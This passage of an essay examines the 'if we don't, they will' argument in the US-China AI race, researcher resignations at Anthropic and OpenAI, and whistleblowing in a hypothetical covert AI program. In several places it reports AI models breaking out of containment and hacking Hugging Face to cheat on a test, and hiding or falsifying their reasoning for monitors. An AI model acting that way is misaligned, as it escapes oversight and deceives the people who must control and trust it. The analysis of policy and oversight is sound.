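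Two cases cannot establish a pattern, especially since we picked both because the men disclosed. Other insiders may have had the same access, distance from their employers and disbelief, but left no record because they said nothing. Rotblat had all three at Los Alamos in 1944, but he went home without telling outsiders about the bomb.

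## How is the race with China used in arguments about frontier AI?

In debates about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, the rival in "if we don't, they will" is usually China. Americans who want to build faster, or to avoid new safety rules, often say that their country is in a race with China and has to win it. They tend to run three claims together:

1. China is close behind.
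2. China is trying to build superintelligence first.
3. If the United States slows down, China will gain a decisive advantage.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because Chinese companies could be close behind without aiming at superintelligence, and a country could badly want superintelligence but be too far behind to benefit from an American delay.

### How the argument spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears about China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money, saying that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the story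 was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, who could make decades of military progress in a few years. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in technology lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

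Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety, because developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their AI. They could do that with a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would leave them "no margin at all for safety".

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October. The allies would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals advanced chips, then offer those rivals a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes his hope for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America as the only superpower.

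In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

Companies soon cited the race with China when asking for other policies. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal, including those for faster data center construction and weaker copyright limits on training data. The government's plan, published that summer, opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for "global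 dominance in AI".

The language had changed little by 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg's call in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" and President Trump's statement the following month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The race with China has served as an argument both for and against selling it chips, because officials have disagreed about what winning means. Several of President Biden's advisers thought that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate for good, so the government restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said America would win if the world ran on American technology, which was a reason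 to sell chips abroad.

### Is China close behind?

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the leading ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

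Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for public questions. However, Willison (2026) reported in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that only one model scored higher than Kimi on another widely used index.

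The gap has probably narrowed. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, put China about a year behind in August 2024. However, all these figures compare models the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so outsiders can't be sure how large the real gap is.

"China is close behind" is still the best supported of the three claims, but it does not show that China could take the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. A company that keeps up partly by copying its competitors may slow down when they do, because it will have less to copy.

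### Is China trying to build superintelligence first?

Aschenbrenner's case rested on a forecast, not on a claim that China was already racing. He wrote about what would happen "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI" and thought Americans should assume that a full Chinese effort was coming. Evidence that China was not racing in 2024 therefore does not refute his case.

Two years later there was still little sign that China's government was racing to build superintelligence. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's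 computing power, as a serious state project would require.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have spent far less on it than American companies. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in his 2025 paper on race rhetoric, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this with approval. Ó hÉigeartaigh states his alternative in the title of another article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. If he is right, an American laboratory that slowed down would lose ground first to other American laboratories.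 *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a similar argument, along with the claim that many prominent promoters of the race stand to gain from it through investment or looser regulation.

These critics are not fully independent of each other. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. The critics' evidence also comes mainly from public documents, which would not have revealed the Soviet biological weapons program. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

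Still, public evidence should carry some weight. In the 1940s, American intelligence officers mistook harmless German physics papers for a trick. A government can easily leave a word out of a published plan, but it would find it harder to hide the data centers and electricity that a large AI project needs. The absence of a central computing effort is therefore better evidence than the wording of the AI+ Initiative.

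American talk of a race could also push China to race. Werner points out that Chinese leaders hear the same warnings as Congress. If they came to believe that the country with the second-best AI would be permanently subject to the first, they would have reason to hurry, or to stop American development by disrupting the supply of chips. Werner fears they might even invade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. She says she does not want China to lead in AI, but she argues that the United States is already ahead and gains little by frightening China.

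### Would slowing down give China a decisive advantage?

Even if China got superintelligence first, its advantage might not be decisive. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces by finding its submarines, shooting down its missiles or sabotaging them with tiny drones. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers think spies would soon eliminate any lead.

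Katzke and Futerman, who also wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that the advantage would be decisive and argue that this makes racing worse. China would have a reason to attack American data centers before the United States could finish building the AI. If an American project succeeded, the few people who controlled an AI stronger than any army could overpower Congress and the courts, and might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

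Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would use a lead over China as Aschenbrenner hoped. He assumed that the government would use part of the lead to work on safety and then press other countries to accept safety rules. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control.

Aschenbrenner calls the main alternative, an international treaty, "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' lead were decisive, a country could cheat by secretly starting a crash program, and every other country would know this was possible. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a program would need so much equipment and electricity that foreign intelligence services would probably notice. They add that inspections need not be perfect if both countries would rather avoid a race. Rendall and colleagues are less optimistic about the long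 run, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware.

### What would safety rules cost?

The answer also depends on what "slowing down" means. Astral Codex Ten accepts that there is a race and tries to estimate how much safety rules would reduce the American lead. The bills it considers would make the largest companies publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and protect whistleblowers. It guesses that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, or a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a top model. People at AI laboratories suggested 1 percent, including delay and extra staff. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1 percent.

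When the essay appeared, the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. The essay compares the cost of safety rules with the effect of American chip policy, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank:

| Scenario | American advantage in computing power |
|---|---|
| Total in 2025 | 10 times |
| Same, with safety rules costing 2 percent | 9.8 times |
| Added in 2026, if nobody smuggles chips to China | 31 times |
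| Added in 2026, if smuggling continues | 10 times |
| Added in 2026, if America also sells China advanced chips | About 2 times |

The essay estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. A loss of 2 percent is log₁₀(1/0.98), or about 0.0088, of a tenfold advantage, so the rules would delay America by roughly three to six days. If a model costs much less than $25 billion to train, the same tests take a larger share of the budget, but even rules costing 10 percent would delay America by only about two to five weeks.

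If American companies paused for six months while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the pause would last about twice as long as Kimi's 93-day gap. Competition with China is therefore a much better argument against such a pause than against safety testing. But most people who want a pause, including the campaign group Pause AI, want one that binds China too.

The essay's author supports AI safety rules, and his figures are rough. They also don't fit well with the recent scores. If China still has about a tenth of America's computing power and its best public model is only three months behind, then extra computing power gives less of a lead than he thought. Safety rules would then reduce America's lead even less than he estimated, but his argument that chip controls matter most would also be weaker.

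Supporters of export controls reply that the chip shortage is hurting Chinese companies. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The chief executive had an interest in getting the bans lifted, but his complaint is also what we would expect if the bans worked.

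### Do people act as if they believe it?

Someone who opposes safety rules because they would help China should be even more worried about selling it advanced chips. Astral Codex Ten complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, support the sales. Sacks argues that Chinese companies will depend on American chips if they can buy them and will develop their own if they cannot. This argument could be sincere, though Astral Codex Ten points out that China has often bought foreign technology and then made its own version anyway. The US government has since allowed Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

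The campaign against California's SB 1047 is harder to defend. The bill would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release. In 2024, a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in AI companies, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". If such tests cost anywhere near 1 percent, that was a large exaggeration.

Supporters of a lead can have a financial interest in it too. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essay appeared, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it invested in chips, energy and data centers. Export controls protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. But Aschenbrenner did say what would change his advice. Once America was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a deal that included safety rules, and he wanted a two-year lead partly so that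 developers could slow down. Others who cite the race to argue against caution should also be able to say how large a lead would be enough.

None of this measures how the argument affects AI researchers. Experimenters could randomly assign researchers to three groups, telling one that Chinese models are three months behind, another that China is trying to build superintelligence, and the third neither. They would then ask all three groups whether they supported a pause and whether they would report a secret project that broke an agreement. If only the claim about China's aims made researchers less cautious, then the claim about the three-month gap, which has the best support, would not be what persuades them.

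### The argument in China

Some Chinese scientists do not share the American picture of the race. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If the Chinese government took their advice, it would not be trying to win the race that many Americans describe.

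But people in China who want more caution face a version of the same argument. According to Astral Codex Ten, China has its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in 2025. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

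## What have safety-minded AI researchers done under race pressure?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that it and its competitor OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Over the next three months other people at the two companies gave similar warnings, some after quitting and some while still in their jobs. Their reasons for staying or leaving involve two versions of the "if we don't, they will" argument: a national version, in which the rival is China, and a company version, in which it is another American laboratory.

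### Why Coxon left

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Coxon had helped make the models more capable, whereas many of the best-known researchers who have left with public warnings had worked on safety.

In his resignation thread on X, Coxon addressed why people who fear the technology still build it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so felt they had to build it themselves, despite the risk. If he is right, the "if we don't, they will" argument influenced people at Anthropic much more than people at OpenAI.

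He described his colleagues a little differently in TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He had talked to many of them before leaving, and they broadly agreed that the industry was taking serious risks. He said they stayed in an atmosphere of "almost resignation", accepting that the race was happening and thinking the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

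Researchers who are resigned to the race hold a slightly different view from those who make the rival argument. Someone who thinks nobody else will act responsibly believes the company's work improves the outcome, and should reconsider if competitors become more careful. A resigned researcher believes only that quitting would change nothing, which is the replaceability argument. To change their mind, they would need evidence that protest can affect the race. Coxon tried to supply some in his thread. He thought American companies were more likely to agree to slow down since a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their containment system and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. He asked researchers whether they should carry on because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

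Leaving cost him money. *Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026), reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, so his warning that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners was a prediction. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead, but four months is a short time to judge a company's motives.

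His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had made much the same argument.

### Hubinger agrees and stays

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The day after Coxon resigned, he replied on X that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one.

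Stanciuc thinks this exchange reveals a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real, but nobody stops because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger may well reason this way, but the posts Stanciuc quotes do not mention a competitor. They show that a senior employee could share Coxon's fear, say so under his own name and keep working, but they do not explain why he stayed.

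### Robinson and the pace of launches

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic* and told National Public Radio that OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

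Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

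In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes the staffer calling his colleagues smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices while the company "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. There was some evidence for this, since the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that failed its safety tests, that same week.

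A launch schedule can keep people working even when nobody mentions a rival. Robert Wilson's division at Los Alamos worked to a similar deadline before the first atomic test. A team that has to finish a safety report before the next launch may likewise have little time to ask whether the launch should happen.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Axios published a second *Scoop* by Mills (2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

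Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports that, because the models responsible were unreleased. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and had already delayed pretraining a model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

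The employees who talked about their bosses' motives feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. That is a different worry from losing to China. Axios did not say how many of its sources worked at each company or held each view, so its report shows that the fear is widespread among people close to these debates, but not how common it is across the whole workforce.

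### The careful company's argument

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a team building its research infrastructure, quit around the same time as Coxon, or about two weeks earlier. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how the company version of the argument works on people who care about safety. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and it becomes easier to justify giving up safety commitments that might slow it down.

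In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually its people came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors, as desirable. The company also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

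This argument depends on how likely a rival is to build if the careful company holds back, and on how much riskier the rival would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful company has a 20 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence and the rival has a 30 percent chance. If the careful company builds first, the risk is 20 percent. If it holds back, the rival builds with probability *p*, and the risk is 30 percent times *p*. Building is safer only if *p* is above 20/30, or about 0.67.

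| Careful company's risk | Rival's risk | Building is safer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 20% | Never |

Racing could itself raise the careful company's risk, as in the third row. The calculation also favors the careful company by assuming that the company wins the race and that the rival's AI then does no harm.

The last row is close to what troubled Zarkesh. The more Anthropic's competitors came to share its concerns, the harder it was to dismiss the possibility that the work was doing harm. People whose self-respect rests on their altruism therefore have a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and China. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's hawkish views of both have held back cooperation, and admits not seeing the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

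We can check part of this by watching how people respond when a competitor does something reassuring. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Laboratories usually keep these figures private, and Zarkesh regards publishing them as an act of good faith that could help companies agree on a common pace. Zarkesh grants that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that favors itself, as someone who distrusts the company could argue. But a person who finds a selfish motive behind every concession will never find evidence against racing.

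### Bengio's letter

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote an open letter on 8 October to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In Bengio (2026), *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, he admits that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. Because of ChatGPT, he could no longer believe this, and he turned to reducing the risks.

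Bengio had set aside his doubts without pointing to a rival. He was doing what Bandura calls disregarding the consequences. His history helps show how a researcher can avoid an uncomfortable question, but it does not show that people who disagree with him today are avoiding it too.

Bengio rejects both versions of the rival argument. Political and business leaders say that China must not reach recursive self-improvement before the United States, and each American company says that it alone would use the technology morally. Bengio answers that neither the countries nor the companies are prepared to build AI safely.

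Bengio disputes how much better it would be for the careful side to win, but he does not deny that the others will go ahead. If the careful company's risk is 80 percent and the rival's is 90 percent, building is safer only when *p* is above 0.89. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks competitors might hold back, but a weaker one to someone who is certain they will not, because even a small reduction in risk would then be worth having. Bengio therefore also needs to show that restraint is possible. He points out that when he briefed the United Nations Security Council on recent AI incidents, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his own.

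Bengio urges people who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies and suggests they join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting the people he is addressing, though LawZero also answers the practical objection that safety researchers have nowhere else to go.

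### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that there are good reasons to stay at an AI company, mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. This advantage matters more as the gap between internal and released models grows, because outsiders cannot study how an unreleased model deceives its monitors unless the company gives them access.

Staff can also influence what a company does. In *evhub's shortform* on LessWrong, Hubinger wrote that a core responsibility of his team was finding places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he invited outsiders to suggest some. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic's overall effect is good, but credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A company with no safety-minded staff would have been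 less likely to do these things.

Resignations could also leave a company with fewer researchers who would object to releasing a dangerous model. Suppose 30 of its 100 senior researchers would object. If 15 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, the share of objectors falls from 30 to 15 percent. The people most likely to follow Bengio's advice are the ones a worried public would most want to stay at the company. After leaving, they would also be unable to see later models, so they could warn people only about what they had already seen.

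A researcher could think Anthropic should never have built a frontier model and still conclude that, now that it has, careful people should work there. That conclusion depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks good to someone who thinks its approaches can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than they can handle. In that case, careful researchers' access and influence may only make a dangerous project run more smoothly. Bengio says that safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the aim of releasing the next model.

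A researcher who stays for these reasons should be able to name something that went differently because they were there, just as MacAskill's defense of Schindler depended on what Schindler did in his factories. They should also be able to say what would make them leave. Zarkesh found the bar "for making decisions that would risk Anthropic falling behind" disturbingly high, which suggests that researchers can influence the company most easily when it has little to lose. The delayed training run is evidence against this.

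### Who spoke, and about what

These researchers have spoken out despite the "if we don't, they will" argument. Hubinger spoke under his own name while employed, the Axios sources spoke anonymously, and Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh spoke after leaving. But most people who share their fear have probably stayed in their jobs. Coxon found broad agreement among colleagues who stayed, and Zarkesh writes that not many people leave Anthropic.

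Other pressures also affect how freely staff talk. Coxon told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, but that OpenAI was more guarded, partly because leaks had made candid discussion difficult. Bot Mutiny relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link between those dismissals and Robinson's departure, but they could reasonably have made other employees more careful.

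These researchers' actions test the company version of the argument better than the national version, because they were objecting to how fast companies were developing AI, and their employers competed mainly with each other. Someone who resigned over a military contract after hearing that China would build the same system would be rejecting the national argument much more directly.

Similar statements from the chief executives also helped. In 2023, Altman and Amodei signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By October 2026, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed him. The public already knew that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build more powerful AI, so Coxon could warn about that work without revealing that it existed.

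## Where does the comparison with weapons programs fail?

Unlike Coxon, a researcher in a covert AI program would have to reveal that the work existed and that it broke an agreement. As far as anyone knows, no AI researcher has faced that choice, and governments are only beginning to discuss agreements. The United States and China took several steps in 2026, but none of them limits what either country may train. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, though *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November the two presidents agreed that humans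 should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Predictions about researchers in a covert program are therefore based on the weapons cases and on how people behave at ordinary AI companies. Some differences between AI and weapons could make disclosure more likely than the history suggests, and others could make it less likely.

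### What could make disclosure more likely?

An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm their own country first. Patriotism would then give them a reason to speak as well as to keep quiet. Katzke and Futerman use this danger to argue that states should not race, but whether it would persuade individual researchers to speak is conjecture. Germs can also harm the country that makes them, and the Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent. The anthrax outbreak of 1979 killed people in Sverdlovsk, yet Pasechnik did not defect for another ten years.

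Many AI researchers have already said in public what they fear, which a recruit to a secret bomb project could hardly have done. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. Some researchers will therefore risk a lot of money to speak freely, but we do not know whether they would also risk prison, or whether a covert program would hire anyone who had signed such a letter.

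An agreement would also give insiders a rule to cite. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers the 13 signers feared were not yet illegal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning the training of new models with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requiring inspectors to approve any training run above 10²². A researcher who learned that a run had used 10²⁵ could then report a violation without having to prove that the model was dangerous. But knowing the rule may not be enough, since Alibek knew about the treaty on biological weapons and worked on them anyway.

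AI researchers can currently leave for other work and find an audience, as Coxon did, while Pasechnik and Alibek had to get out of their country first. An agreement might take some of this freedom away. The draft agreement would restrict research into more capable AI as well as large training runs, so a researcher who wanted to stay at the frontier might have no legal job to go to. Inspectors would also track where people with the relevant skills worked. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors might notice if some disappeared. Peierls checked on German physicists in much the same way.

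### What could make it less likely?

When Germany surrendered, everyone at Los Alamos knew that the race they had joined was over. It is hard to imagine an event from which AI researchers could learn the same thing, because a rival could hide its research or start again. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors might establish that a rival had no large secret data center, but not that its scientists had stopped working. Still, no scientist is known to have quit the Manhattan Project over the surrender, so the lack of such an event may matter less than it seems.

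Managers could also more easily describe AI work as harmless. Biopreparat's senior scientists knew they were growing germs for weapons, but the code for a forbidden model may look much like the code for a legal one. The draft agreement allows exemptions for purposes such as safety testing, medicine and self-driving vehicles, and some of these exemptions could permit larger training runs. A manager could tell staff that their project had an exemption and that the paperwork was secret. Nobody has tested how many researchers would believe this.

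The evidence about pay is limited. Kokotajlo's shares show how much money can be at stake, but he chose to speak, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A government might pay less than a company. High pay is not unique to AI either, since Alibek earned as much as a minister.

If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people could know about it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who could report a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centers. If each insider has an independent 1 percent chance of speaking out, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does so is about 94 percent with 287 insiders and about 26 percent with 30.

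*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* forecasts that AI will do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and perhaps all of it. If AI did all of it, a secret project would need computing power but no human experts. Companies are already automating their research, which supports the direction of this forecast, but how few people a project could need is conjecture. Someone would still have to order the project and maintain the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests training AI systems to refuse to help break an agreement and to report violations themselves. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it could disclose that they had done so.

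Finally, a state could recruit people who already believed that the rival was cheating. Dimona's security officers screened recruits, and a covert AI program could rely on a small group that was vetted and kept under surveillance. But the state might struggle to find enough people who held this belief and had the right skills. The draft agreement quotes the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If many of those people feared the technology, the program would have few candidates, unless the state could persuade them that their fear was a reason to join.

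### When safety becomes the reason to race

Bohr's fear of a nuclear arms race led him to argue for international control. Someone who fears superintelligent AI can instead conclude that their own side must build it first, because it might escape control, somebody is going to build it, and their side would take more care than anyone else. Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument for the United States, and Zarkesh described another at Anthropic. Nobody has documented a government using the argument to staff a secret AI project, but it would appeal to people who fear AI, who might otherwise be the most likely to expose such a project.

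Evidence that the technology is more dangerous than expected can strengthen this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our project has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI and the rival's has a 20 percent chance. If we hold back, the rival will build with probability 0.9, so the risk is 0.9 × 20, or 18 percent. Building looks 8 percentage points safer. If researchers then discover that both projects are twice as dangerous as they thought, the risk is 20 percent if we build and 36 percent if we hold back, so building looks 16 points safer. In the earlier calculation, the hazard made building harder to justify because it was the same whoever built the weapon, whereas here it depends on who builds.

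The argument is more sensitive to news about the rival. If inspections left only a 10 percent chance that the rival would build, our project would have to be more than ten times as safe as the rival's to justify going ahead. A working agreement would therefore remove most of the careful side's reason to race.

A covert program might not be more careful than its rivals. It could not invite outside evaluators or publish its failures for others to study, and it would have to hurry in case somebody found it. Even if a researcher was right that her company was more careful than its competitors, she could be wrong to expect the same care from a secret government project that had hired her and her colleagues.

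### Three researchers in a secret program

Suppose that two rival states have signed an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ operations. One of them secretly trains a model with 10²⁵. The draft agreement calculates that 16 H100s, a high-end chip made by Nvidia, would need 7.3 days for 10²² operations. If larger clusters were equally efficient, the times would be:

| Number of chips | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
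|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect sites with more than about 10,000 of these chips but may miss smaller ones. The state in this example uses 1,000 chips, so insiders may be the only people who can reveal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, five of which include whistleblower protections. But they also note that smaller sites employ fewer people.

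The program has 40 staff. Officials tell them that the rival is cheating too, and show them a summary of the intelligence but not the evidence behind it. Ruth, Felix and Nora, who work there, all say, "If we don't, they will."

Ruth joined because of the threat, and she would stop if she learned the rival was keeping to the agreement. Suppose she puts the chance that it is cheating at 70 percent. Inspectors then visit the site her superiors suspect and find nothing. If such a visit would uncover real cheating 60 percent of the time, her estimate should fall to 48 percent. A second clean visit, with the same chance of finding any cheating, should lower it to 27 percent. She might then resign or disclose, although Alibek waited most of a year after seeing that the American laboratories were abandoned.

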